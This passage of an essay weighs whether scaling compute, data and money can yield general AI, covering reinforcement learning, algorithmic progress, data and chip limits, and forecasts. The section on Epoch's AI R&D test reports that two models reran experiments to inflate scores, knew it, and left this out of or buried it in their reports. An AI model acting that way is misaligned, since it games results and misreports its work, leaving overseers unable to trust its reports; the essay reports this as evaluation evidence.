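| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 38.2% | 62.5% | 15.0% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 53.6% | 71.4% | 79.7% |
| AIME 2024 (contest mathematics) | 9.3% | 36.7% | 87.3% |
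| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 30.7% | 38.0% | 61.0% |

GPT-4.5 was better than GPT-4o at everything in the table, and by a large margin on factual questions. But on mathematics and programming, where developers had begun to use reinforcement learning heavily, it was far behind a model that cost a small fraction as much to run. On the Capabilities Index, Epoch AI puts GPT-4.5 at 137.6, about 2 points above the trend line for models that answer directly, but the reasoning model o1 had reached 142.7 two months earlier.

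GPT-4.5 cost developers $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens. In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 at $2 and $8, and announced that it would stop offering GPT-4.5 to developers in July. It said GPT-4.1 offered similar or better performance on many important tasks, at much lower cost and with less delay. Epoch's figures support this, as GPT-4.1 scored 137.5 on the index, practically the same as GPT-4.5. OpenAI also wanted to use GPT-4.5's chips for other models.

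Sceptics read the episode as the end of scaling, because OpenAI had used ten times the compute to train a model that it replaced within five months, and the replacement's low price came from better methods. Supporters of scaling reply that the model performed as the scaling law predicted, and that the law had never implied a larger gain from a tenfold increase. They add that OpenAI used its next compute for reinforcement learning because that gave more improvement for the same compute at the time, and that reinforcement learning works better when it starts from a stronger pre-trained model.

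The second reading explains more of the facts, including the large gain on factual questions and the position above the trend line. But if a company can get the same index score at a thirtieth of the price by improving its methods, pre-training scale was not what limited the usefulness of its models in 2025. GPT-4.5 is therefore good evidence against the idea that scaling text prediction was the best way forward. It provides little evidence for or against the strong claim, which also covers reinforcement learning and inference-time compute.

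### How reinforcement learning raises ability

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, gave the first detailed account of how to train a reasoning model. For each problem with a known answer, the model writes a group of solutions, for example 16. A checking program gives each solution a mark, say 1 if its answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The training program then compares each mark with the group's average and adjusts the model's parameters so that the tokens in better-than-average solutions become more likely and those in worse-than-average solutions less likely.

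The procedure does not require people to write out the reasoning. DeepSeek applied it directly to a pre-trained model, and the model's score on the 2024 AIME contest rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. During training, its solutions grew longer and it began to correct its own mistakes, because solutions with such corrections were more often right.

The procedure works only if the model sometimes succeeds. If all 16 solutions are wrong, they all get the average mark, and the model learns nothing from them. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts has a 1.6% chance of at least one success in a group of 16, compared with 56% for a model that solves it once in twenty attempts. A better pre-trained model can therefore learn from harder problems, which is one way the gains from a new method depend on earlier scaling.

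DeepSeek's own experiments also suggest that a small model can learn abilities from a larger one that it has trouble discovering through reinforcement learning. A model with 32 billion parameters scored 47.0% on AIME after reinforcement learning, but 72.6% when it was instead trained to imitate solutions written by the full-sized R1, which has 671 billion parameters.

In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to compare training recipes. They found that the share of problems solved follows an S-shaped curve as compute grows. In the middle of the curve, each tenfold increase in compute brings a similar gain, which agrees with Amodei's remark about contest mathematics, but the curve later levels off. Many details of the recipe affected only how quickly a model approached its limit, but some choices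 raised the limit. With a stable recipe, the team could predict the results of a 100,000 GPU-hour run from its early part.

This kind of ceiling applies to a given model, training recipe and set of problems. A developer who gets close to it can look for harder problems whose answers a computer can still check. It is hard to check a business strategy this way when it takes three years to succeed or fail.

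There is also some dispute about what the model learns. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models did better with a single attempt, but the original models solved more problems when each model had hundreds of attempts and only one had to be right. On this evidence, reinforcement learning made the models more reliable at things they could already do occasionally. However, the study covered fairly small models and the short training runs of the time, and it seems unlikely that a purely pre-trained model could produce the proofs of 2026 even occasionally. Reliability still matters a great deal, because a proof of 100 steps fails if one step is wrong.

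### What more computing at the time of use adds

Writing out a chain of reasoning helps because a model does a fixed amount of arithmetic for each token. A single prediction can't solve a problem that needs more sequential steps than the network has layers. When the model writes down an intermediate result, the next prediction can use it, so a longer chain allows more steps.

The other way to use inference-time compute is to make several attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With p at 1%, ten attempts give about a 10% chance of success and a hundred give about 63%. This helps only if something can pick out the right attempt. A computer can do this for a program or a formal proof. For other problems, the developer can take the most common answer, which helps when the right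 answer is more common than any single wrong one.

For OpenAI's o1 and o3 models, each tenfold increase in the compute used to answer questions added about 5 or 6 percentage points to test scores. OpenAI reported that o1 averaged 74% on the 2024 AIME contest with one attempt per problem. Taking the most common of 64 answers raised this to 83%, and choosing among 1,000 attempts with a learned scoring program raised it to 93%. In December 2024, the following model, o3, scored 75.7% on the first set of ARC puzzles with limited compute and 87.5% with 172 times as much.

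Better training can reduce some of this expense. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, at about 40 minutes per task, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7% at about 75 minutes. Developers can use the time saved for harder tasks.

### Dividing the gains between compute and method

Epoch's index allows some rough tests of the effect of model size. The Chinese company Alibaba released six sizes of its Qwen2.5-Coder model in 2024, all with much the same training. The smallest, with half a billion parameters, scored 87, and the largest, with 32 billion, scored 119. Size clearly matters, although the gain shrank from 15 points when the size first tripled to about 3 points when it last doubled.

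Other comparisons hold size constant. In July 2025 Alibaba released two versions of a model with 235 billion parameters. The version that answers directly scored 139, and the one that reasons first scored 145. Google's open Gemma models stayed at about 30 billion parameters for three generations, while their scores rose from 122 in June 2024 to 131 in March 2025 and 142 in April 2026. The last score is well above that of GPT-4.5, which was presumably many times larger. The number of parameters explains almost none of these differences. Better methods explain only part of them, since small models also learn from the outputs of larger ones and the amount of training may have grown.

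Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, collected more than 200 results from models published between 2012 and 2023, measured on the same two collections of text. They fitted a scaling law with an added term that lets each parameter and token become more valuable each calendar year. They estimated that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every 8 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. Because developers increased their compute even faster, the researchers attributed most of the improvement to scale.

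That estimate is now mainly of historical interest. It measures loss, and its data end before the first reasoning models. It also assumes that a better algorithm saves the same proportion of compute for small and large models, which turned out to be wrong.

The estimate by Ho and colleagues implies that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested this estimate by removing the main inventions of the period from small modern models and measuring how much more compute the models then needed. Together, these inventions accounted for a factor of less than 10. Other inventions that the team found in the literature contributed a further factor of less than 10, so the combined factor was below 100.

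The researchers found the missing part by training transformers and the older LSTMs with different amounts of compute. Loss falls faster with compute for transformers, so their advantage is small in small models and grows with size. By extrapolating to the largest models of 2023, the team could explain a factor of 6,930, most of it due to the change from LSTMs to transformers.

A small difference in exponents can have a large effect. Suppose that the reducible loss of an old method falls as C^(−0.10) and that of a new one as C^(−0.15), where C is compute relative to a starting point at which both perform equally. To match the new method at compute C, the old one needs C^1.5, which is C^0.5 times as much. The new method is therefore 10 times as efficient at 100 times the starting compute, and 100 times as efficient at 10,000 times. A laboratory that compared the two only at the starting point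 would find no advantage in the new method.

If this is right, there is no single way to divide progress between scale and method, because the largest gains from new methods depended on scale, and that much scale was only worthwhile with a new method. The transformer would have made little difference on the hardware of 2012, and much of the hardware of 2023 would have been wasted on LSTMs. This fits the weak claim very well. A defender of the strong claim can still say that the transformer has already been invented, and that later methods mostly save compute.

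Estimates of algorithmic progress are higher for the period since 2023. Genewein and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Ho and others that measured progress by test results instead of loss, and so included gains from post-training. It estimates that algorithmic efficiency grows sixfold per year, twice the rate Genewein and colleagues use in their own calculation. At that rate, better algorithms would account for about 58% of the growth in effective compute instead of 45%. A developer that froze its methods at the end of 2026 and only bought more hardware would keep roughly 40% to 55% of the present rate of growth. These figures do not account for the problem that Gundlach and colleagues found, and a sixfold yearly gain at the frontier may be much smaller for small models.

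Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) addresses the same question by examining the timing of progress. It fits eight kinds of curve to the early part of four records of progress and checks how well each curve predicts the later part. For three of the four, two straight lines described the data best, one for models that answer directly and one for reasoning models. The reasoning models started higher and then improved two to three times as fast. Epoch points out that developers began using more reinforcement learning, more inference-time compute and longer chains of reasoning within the same few months. Two of these changes are also ways of spending compute, so the result is weaker evidence for method over scale than it appears.

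The acceleration may also be narrower than it looks. The three records that show it consist largely of mathematics and programming, which developers had chosen to focus on in training. The fourth, WeirdML V2, gives a model only five attempts to submit working code for an unusual machine-learning problem, without external tools. Epoch found no acceleration there, but it had only about a year of earlier data for comparison.

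Outsiders can no longer tell how much of the newest models' improvement comes from scale. The newsletter Latent Space described GPT-6 Astra as the first model from Stargate, OpenAI's new generation of data centres, and as "lightly looped", a term for networks that pass their data through the same layers more than once. The model therefore combined more compute with a change in architecture, and OpenAI has not published a comparison with either one alone. Even with the extra compute, the model did not lead in every field. It scored a record 170 on Epoch's index for mathematics, but its 164 on the software engineering index was below Claude Fable 5.1's 167, according to Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*.

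### What the newest models still get wrong

Factual knowledge follows model size more closely than any other ability. On AA-Omniscience, a test of knowledge in many fields, Artificial Analysis found that accuracy was strongly related to the number of parameters among models whose size is public. GPT-4.5's result on factual questions fits this pattern. Recognising what one doesn't know is a separate ability. To measure it, the firm also tracks how often a model without the right answer gives a wrong one instead of admitting that it doesn't know. In November 2026 the rate was 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. In October it was 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

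If two models both know the answers to 60% of the questions, one with a guessing rate of 59% gives wrong answers to 24% of all questions, and one with a rate of 4% gives wrong answers to fewer than 2%. A low rate doesn't prove that a model is good, because a model that never answered would have a rate of zero. But the large differences between leading models from the same autumn suggest that the rate depends mainly on how developers train a model to handle uncertainty. More scale reduces the number of questions a model can't answer, but doesn't by itself stop the model from guessing on those that remain.

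Learning from experience is another weakness. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) introduced a test in July of whether models improve at a complex board game by playing it repeatedly, and the first results suggested that they struggle to. Hendrycks and colleagues call this ability long-term memory storage, though a game tests only part of it. High scores also don't guarantee useful work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two that lead its index.

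The weakness most relevant to the strong claim is in research itself. If models could invent new training methods, the distinction between the strong and the weak claim would matter much less, because scaling present methods would produce the missing ideas. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, October 2026) reports Epoch's first test of whether they can. Epoch chose a recent invention by human researchers, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. It asked two models that had never seen the SDPO paper, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, to develop a new post-training method that would beat a strong existing one. Each model had 3,000 GPU-hours for experiments and no internet access.

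Neither Sol's method nor Fable 5's came close to matching SDPO's gain. On a generous reading, Sol's achieved 35% of it, but slowed training considerably. When Owen and Bye compared scores after similar training times and excluded improvements that broke the rules, the figure fell to 15%, and even that seems to have come from copying earlier methods. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

Both models nevertheless presented their work as a success. They had repeated almost identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and their notes show that they knew this would inflate the result. Fable 5 wrote that it was doing this "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its final report mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol's left them out. A laboratory that used these models would have to check all their results, which would reduce the benefit of using them.

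Newer models did better, though perhaps by recalling a known method rather than devising one. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, which it apparently remembered from its training data. Fable 5.1 also tried to rebuild SDPO but gave up after several bad results. Neither model matched the original paper, so carrying out the idea was hard even for models that already had it.

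The test covers a single invention, so it doesn't show how often models would fail at others. Most people would also fail it, so a system could fail and still count as general AI by the median-person standard of Genewein and colleagues. Epoch plans to repeat the test as new models appear, and results from larger models that have not seen the answer will be more useful for judging the scaling claim.

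## Whether data, chips, power and money can keep growing

Epoch can repeat that test on larger models only if developers find the text, chips, electricity and money to train them. The supply of these inputs does not determine whether scale would be enough, but a shortage could stop developers before they reach general AI even if the strong claim is true. Shortages also affect how soon anyone can test the claim and how much future progress has to come from better methods.

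### How much text is left

In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimate that the public, human-written text useful for training amounts to about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval of 100 to 1,000 trillion. They started from Google's index of about 250 billion web pages, with some 7,000 bytes of plain text per page and 4 bytes per token. Allowing for the uncertainty in each figure, they estimated that the index holds 510 trillion tokens.

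They then adjusted this estimate for quality and repetition. Much of the web is low-quality text, and filtering experiments suggested that developers can use only 10% to 40% of it without harming the model. But a model can learn from the same text several times, which makes the effective supply 2 to 5 times as large. Keeping a fifth of the text and counting it three times gives roughly 300 trillion tokens.

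Training sets had been growing by a factor of 2.4 a year, and the largest had reached 10 to 15 trillion tokens by 2024. On that trend, developers would use the whole stock of text in about 2028, with an 80% interval of 2026 to 2032. The date depends on how developers divide compute between model size and training text. If they used five times the Chinchilla ratio of tokens to parameters, the text would run out a year earlier.

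The first version of the study, from 2022, predicted that high-quality text would run out by 2024. It counted only about 10 trillion tokens, because it assumed that a good training set needed many books and scientific papers. Other researchers then found that carefully filtered web pages can work better than such collections, and that repeating text does little harm at first. These better methods made the usable stock many times larger.

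Elon Musk and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, have both suggested that the data are already exhausted. OpenMined's *No, AI hasn't run out of data* objects that almost all of these language models learned from the public web. There is much more text elsewhere. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that social media platforms and messaging apps each hold about a quadrillion tokens. But demand grows so fast that using all of this text would delay the shortage by only about a year and a half, and it would badly violate people's privacy.

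### What repeated text is worth

Training on the same text again helps less each time. Villalobos and colleagues took their figure from experiments by Muennighoff and others, who estimated that a repeated dataset can be worth at most as much as fresh text 3 to 15 times its size. Reaching the upper end would require a very wasteful number of repetitions.

The Chinchilla formula can't describe this, because it doesn't distinguish the examples a model sees from the different examples that exist. Bryant and Liu (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, propose a formula that does:

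L = E + (L₀ − E) · h/(1 + h), where h = a/N^α + b/T^β + c·N^γ/D^δ

N is again the number of parameters, but D is now the number of different examples, and T is the total number seen in training, including repeats. L₀ is the loss of a model that has learned nothing, and the fraction h/(1 + h) keeps the loss between L₀ and the irreducible loss E. The three terms of h represent a model that is too small, training that is too short, and overfitting, which means memorising the examples instead of learning what they have in common.

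More compute can shrink the first two terms, but the overfitting term depends only on model size and the number of different examples. With unlimited training, the middle term disappears. The best model size then balances the other two terms, and setting the derivative to zero shows that this size grows as D^(δ/(α+γ)). Beyond that size, making the model larger raises the lowest loss it can reach, however much compute is available. When Bryant and Liu trained small networks on 60,000 images of handwritten digits, the best size was around 250,000 parameters.

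Villalobos and colleagues calculated that developers could enlarge a model without adding training text, and that the gains would be equivalent to as much as a hundredfold increase in compute before levelling off. Bryant and Liu are more pessimistic. If they are right, the model's error eventually starts to rise.

Their formula had the lowest median error in 16 of 18 tests that used smaller runs to predict larger ones. But nobody knows where the turn would come for a frontier model. Their own experiments used small networks, and only one of the five published language-model datasets they examined includes repeated text.

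### Text written by models

Models can also write their own training text. OpenAI's models alone reportedly produced 100 billion words a day in 2024, or about 36 trillion a year. But Villalobos and colleagues summarise experiments by Shumailov and others that found "model collapse", in which text becomes more uniform and less realistic when each model learns from the previous model's output.

Errors can accumulate when models are trained on the output of earlier models. Suppose a researcher estimates average height from 100 people, a program generates 100 artificial heights around that estimate, and the next researcher sees only those. Each round adds a new sampling error, so if the spread of heights stays the same, the expected squared error after 100 rounds is 100 times that of the first. Rare cases are the most likely to be lost. A word that makes up one in a thousand of the original text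 has a 90% chance of being absent from a sample of 100 words, and a model that only copies the frequencies in that sample can never produce it.

The result changes if each researcher keeps all the earlier data. In round k the new batch is only one part in k of the total, so its error counts for 1/k as much. The squared errors then add up to 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + ..., which never exceeds 1.65 times the original. This supports the main reply to the collapse experiments, which is that mixing human text with the synthetic text reduces the damage. Gerstgrasser and others found this, as did Shumailov's own group. Developers who keep their old collections can avoid the worst case, but the extra text may still teach the model nothing. Villalobos and colleagues cite studies in which models trained on synthetic data improved more slowly with scale.

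Synthetic data help most when something other than the model can check them. AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, learned from games against itself, and the rules determined who had won. AlphaGeometry learned geometry entirely from synthetic problems. Proof checkers and program tests also provide information that was not in the model. A shortage of text is therefore much less serious for mathematics and programming than for fields such as history or management, where checking an answer may take as much work as writing it.

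### Chips and data centres

An AI chip needs a processor, high-bandwidth memory to supply it with data quickly, and advanced packaging to join the two. In 2025 the four largest designers of AI chips used more than 90% of the world's supply of this memory and packaging, but only about 12% of its most advanced processor production, according to Epoch AI. Because they already had nearly all of the memory and packaging, they could not get many more chips by outbidding phone makers, and needed their suppliers to build more factories.

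The supply of AI chips has nevertheless grown quickly. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows by a factor of 2.5 a year. Training compute for the leading language models has grown faster, by a factor of 5 a year since 2020, which is possible only because developers use more chips for each run and train for longer.

The largest data centres now draw as much power as a city. In November 2026, the site that Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, had about 1,037 megawatts of capacity for its computing hardware, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). Colossus 2 in Memphis had 946 megawatts and OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, had 824. San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average. The data centre figures are estimates, mostly accurate to within a factor of 1.4, and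 exclude power for cooling. The largest site under construction, Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, should reach 2,263 megawatts in 2028.

Building at this scale takes about two years. In 2025 Epoch AI argued that lengthening construction times would slow the growth of compute. For example, Meta took six months to add 10,000 chips, whereas sites for hundreds of thousands of chips usually take one to two years. A company that wants to see what one model earns before it orders the next site has to wait longer at each step. Delays already affect spending. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Microsoft cut its 2026 forecast by $5 billion in October because other firms were late in delivering capacity.

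### What the next tenfold increases require

At a growth rate of 5 times a year, training compute increases tenfold every 17 months. The table extends that trend from Grok 4, a model released in July 2025 that took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train. Epoch AI has listed it as the largest known training run, though newer models whose developers publish no figures may well have used more.

The third column assumes that all the compute goes into pre-training at the Chinchilla ratio of 20 tokens per parameter. The last column gives the number of Nvidia H100s needed to finish in 100 days, assuming each can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and spends 40% of that capacity on useful work.

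| Operations | Date on trend | Tokens | H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10²⁶ | July 2025 | 41 trillion | 0.14 million |
| 5 × 10²⁷ | December 2026 | 129 trillion | 1.4 million |
| 5 × 10²⁸ | May 2028 | 408 trillion | 14 million |
| 5 × 10²⁹ | late 2029 | 1,291 trillion | 145 million |

The December 2026 run would use all of Colossus 2, the known site with the most computing power, equivalent to 1.5 million H100 chips. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion site to have the equivalent of 3.7 million H100s in January 2028, and the run that year would need almost four times as many. At the efficiency planned for Hyperion, the 2028 run would draw about 6.4 gigawatts, nearly three times as much as Fairwater. Its developer would have to link several sites or train for much longer.

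Public text runs out first, since the 2028 training run would need more than the estimated 300 trillion tokens available. This limits only pre-training on human text, and developers can put the remaining compute into reinforcement learning or synthetic data. Growth in compute may last somewhat longer. *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) examines power, chip manufacturing, data and the delays in moving signals between chips, and concludes that training runs of 2 × 10²⁹ operations will likely be feasible by 2030. The trend in the table would reach that size in 2029.

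A newer analysis, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), finds that the main limit is economic. It estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used perhaps 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. They can outgrow the rest of the industry by taking a larger share, but if they quadruple their compute every year while the world total triples, they will hold about 80% of it within five years. After that, they could keep quadrupling only if the world more than doubled its spending on AI chips and data centres every year. Doubling every year from $1 trillion in 2027 would bring spending to $8 trillion in 2030, close to 8% of today's world output. The analysis concludes that such spending would be feasible only if AI greatly accelerated economic growth.

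### Who pays

Fitzgerald reports that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expect capital spending of $720 billion to $740 billion in 2026. In the third quarter they spent over $210 billion, 84% more than a year earlier. Not all of this is for AI, and only part of the AI spending is for training.

There is some disagreement about whether developers can raise enough money. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) argues that money is unlikely to be the immediate limit, because Anthropic's building programme attracted nearly $50 billion in loans even though the company had less than $9 billion in annualised revenue when it announced the plan. In the largest deal, investors committed $34.5 billion for Google-designed chips that Anthropic will lease for five years. The chip company Broadcom, which profits when more of these chips are installed, promised to cover most losses on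 $30 billion of that. Investors accepted 5.75% interest on most of the protected debt but demanded 8.5% on the remaining $4.5 billion, which Broadcom does not protect and which is also repaid last.

The Information, by contrast, describes capital as the main bottleneck. It cites Nvidia head Jensen Huang's estimate that a gigawatt of capacity can cost $50 billion. Both views can be right, since its discussion featured executives from smaller cloud companies without backers like Broadcom or Google. The Anthropic deals also show how much lenders depend on such backing. In the chip deal, they lent only 13% of the money without protection, so if demand fell short, the suppliers would lose sales and have to cover the debts at the same time.

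### Efficiency and returns

Better efficiency makes each of these supplies go further. Epoch AI finds that the cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* also reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6 times. But cheaper use also attracts more use, and efficiency gains have so far not left chips idle. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* found that demand for tokens seemed to be growing much faster than supply, and the price of an hour on a GPU had risen by about 30% that year.

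The argument that returns are falling starts from the Chinchilla scaling law, under which the second tenfold increase in compute beyond Chinchilla reduces loss (the model's prediction error) by only about 70% as much as the first. Training costs grow 3.5 times a year, so each tenfold increase also costs about six times as much as the one before. But investors care about revenue rather than prediction error, and a small improvement can be worth a lot if it lets a model finish a job it used to fail.

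IEEE ComSoc (2025) cites a calculation that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle planned to add $2 trillion in AI assets by 2030. If these assets lose 20% of their value each year, the loss would be $400 billion a year, more than the five companies' combined profits in 2025. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) points out that AI companies' total computing costs also rise with each new customer, and that they often have to buy computing capacity before they know the demand.

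Comparing future costs with past profits leaves out the rapid growth in sales. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $47 billion in May 2026. Its spending on compute reached an annual rate of nearly $40 billion in the third quarter. Revenue at the May rate would cover that but leave little for salaries and other costs. How the cloud companies fare depends on whether such growth lasts for the life of the chips.

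Financial analysts don't expect spending to keep doubling. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* gives a consensus forecast that the large cloud companies will spend $1.1 trillion in 2027 and between $1.1 trillion and $1.2 trillion a year from then until 2030. If a developer's training budget levelled off in the same way, its compute would grow only as fast as chips became cheaper, by a factor of about 1.49 a year. A tenfold increase would then take almost six years instead of 17 months.

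Progress need not slow by as much. If algorithms kept becoming three times as efficient each year, the rate that Genewein and colleagues use, effective compute would still grow tenfold in about 18 months, compared with about 10 months now. Nearly three-quarters of that growth, on a logarithmic scale, would come from better algorithms. This estimate may be too optimistic, because Gundlach and colleagues found that the largest gains from new algorithms appeared only as compute grew.

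## What researchers and forecasters expect from scale

By April 2025, the leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted general AI within five years, according to *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast progress (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025). But in a survey of researchers published a month earlier by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, 76% of respondents thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield general AI.

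### What the surveys asked

AAAI (2025) surveyed 475 people, about 20% of them students. About 67% worked mainly in universities and 19% in corporate research. Respondents chose which topics to answer. Slightly over 55% answered the questions on reasoning and only 31% answered those on robots and other embodied AI, so fewer than 475 may have answered the one on AGI. Even if only 31% (about 147 people) did, the sampling error would be roughly 7 percentage points, far too small to overturn the majority. Self-selection is a bigger concern, since people with strong views may have been more likely to reply.

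The survey question set no date, so even someone who expected AGI within ten years, after one new idea, should have answered "unlikely". The result therefore counts against the strong claim but not the weak one. The meaning of "current approaches" has also changed. The first reasoning models were about six months old when the survey came out, so some respondents may have been thinking mainly of text prediction.

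According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, the weaknesses named in the accompanying report included poor long-term planning and causal reasoning, and the inability to learn continuously. The memory scores and game tests in earlier sections support the last of these criticisms. Of the respondents on reasoning, 61.8% thought that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic, meaning based on explicit rules and logic. That expectation has not held up well, because language models have since reached gold-medal standard in mathematics by writing out their reasoning as text, although symbolic proof checkers help to verify some of their results.

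*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) discusses another survey, about timing, that 2,778 researchers answered in autumn 2023. The median date for machines outperforming people at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than in the previous year's survey. The median date for all occupations becoming fully automatable was 2116. But occupations consist of tasks, so machines that outperform people at every task should also make every occupation automatable. Sarma and colleagues explain that the later date also allows for deployment, but the question asked when automation would become possible. The answers to these similar questions differ by 69 years, so the researchers probably have no settled forecast.

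The Forecasting Research Institute's report on its expert panel, LEAP, originally gave 23% as the experts' probability of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. The panellists had instead predicted what share of the panel would choose the rapid scenario as the best description of 2030. Someone certain that progress would be moderate could still expect 23% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario. The institute corrected the report after a reader objected, according to the discussion of *Introducing LEAP*.

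### What the critics think is missing

Several prominent critics of scaling reject only the claim that scale alone is enough for general AI. In November 2025 Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, told Patel (2025), in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025) reports that he roughly dates an age of research from 2012, an age of scaling from 2020 and another age of research from 2026. According to The Decoder (2025), Sutskever later clarified that scaling would keep bringing improvements but that "something important" would still be missing.

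Sutton's doubts are about language models rather than computation. He wants systems that keep learning from the results of their own actions. This is consistent with the bitter lesson, since such systems could also use more computation. Hassabis has said that developers should push scaling as far as it will go, but that AGI may take one or two more breakthroughs. His forecast that AGI will arrive soon therefore doesn't depend on scale alone being enough.

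Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, regards language models as a dead end on the way to human-level AI. He argues that text contains too little information about the physical world, and that machines should learn to predict it from video and other sensory data. AAAI's chapter on embodied AI goes further, arguing that a system that only watches video cannot learn how it should act. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus expects neural networks to remain unreliable unless developers combine them with symbolic reasoning. LeCun and Marcus reject the weak claim as well, at least for language models, because they think the main obstacle is the kind of system rather than its size.

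Amodei comes closest in this group to the strong claim, since he thinks clever new techniques matter little compared with his seven ingredients. The position of Yoshua Bengio, who contributed to AAAI's chapter on AGI, is less clear. The international safety report he chaired in 2026 describes a slowdown, steady progress and a sharp acceleration as all plausible before 2030.

Sutskever and Hassabis disagree with Amodei about whether general AI needs another invention, and they could accept every scaling law in this debate and still disagree. In 2026, several forecasters began to argue that AI would soon make that invention itself.

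### How forecasts moved

Greenblatt had thought that by August 2025 models might complete programming tasks that take a person eight hours, with a 50% success rate, but they fell short of this (*My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, 2025). Although progress was faster than before, training runs much larger than GPT-4's had not produced very large jumps.

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, brought its forecasts forward in the spring. The forecasts concern stages in the automation of AI companies. The first stage is an Automated Coder, an AI system that a company would rather keep than all its human software engineers. In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that Kokotajlo's median date for the Automated Coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines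 Update* that the forecasts hardly changed in August.

The forecasts changed much more in November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now all expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. A company would prefer such a system to a team of the best human researchers working without AI. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

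Their main evidence is an estimate by METR, an independent evaluator that spent three months inside Anthropic. METR judged that the company was progressing at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. On a logarithmic scale, that implies that AI sped up progress by a factor of 2^0.8, or about 1.7. Even under the project's most aggressive model, the forecast chance of such a large effect by November had been less than 4%.

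However, METR would not have been surprised by an overall speed-up anywhere between 1.3 and 3. If AI caused 80% of the speed-up, its contribution would be between 1.2 and 2.4. Lifland and colleagues also warn that they published quickly and could not settle why their earlier model was wrong. Their simpler extrapolations mostly give dates in the second half of 2027 or mid-2028, but several use figures from Anthropic or its staff, so they are not fully independent of one another.

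Dwarkesh Patel, whose interviews with Amodei and Sutskever appear above, reached a similar view from mathematics. An earlier Limitless Podcast episode gave his estimate of a 60% chance of AGI by 2040. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030.

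The philosopher Toby Ord objected that AI can prove theorems but shows little sign of asking powerful questions or founding new fields. Patel accepts much of this but thinks it matters less in AI research. Mathematicians want understanding, so they often value a proof for the theory behind it. An AI company mainly wants to know whether a change makes training cheaper or the model better, which an experiment can show. A persistent system that combines and tests known ideas could therefore make large gains without deep new theory. Patel cites the AI researcher Sholto Douglas's view that people could have invented the transformer two years earlier from existing ideas.

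In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) still says that present models lack basic learning abilities and that this limits their usefulness at work. He argues that scaling will produce good AI researchers, and that these will find the missing methods. Epoch's test, in which two models failed to match a recent human invention, is the most direct evidence against this argument so far. One test cannot settle the matter, but it shows that a measurable goal is not enough by itself.

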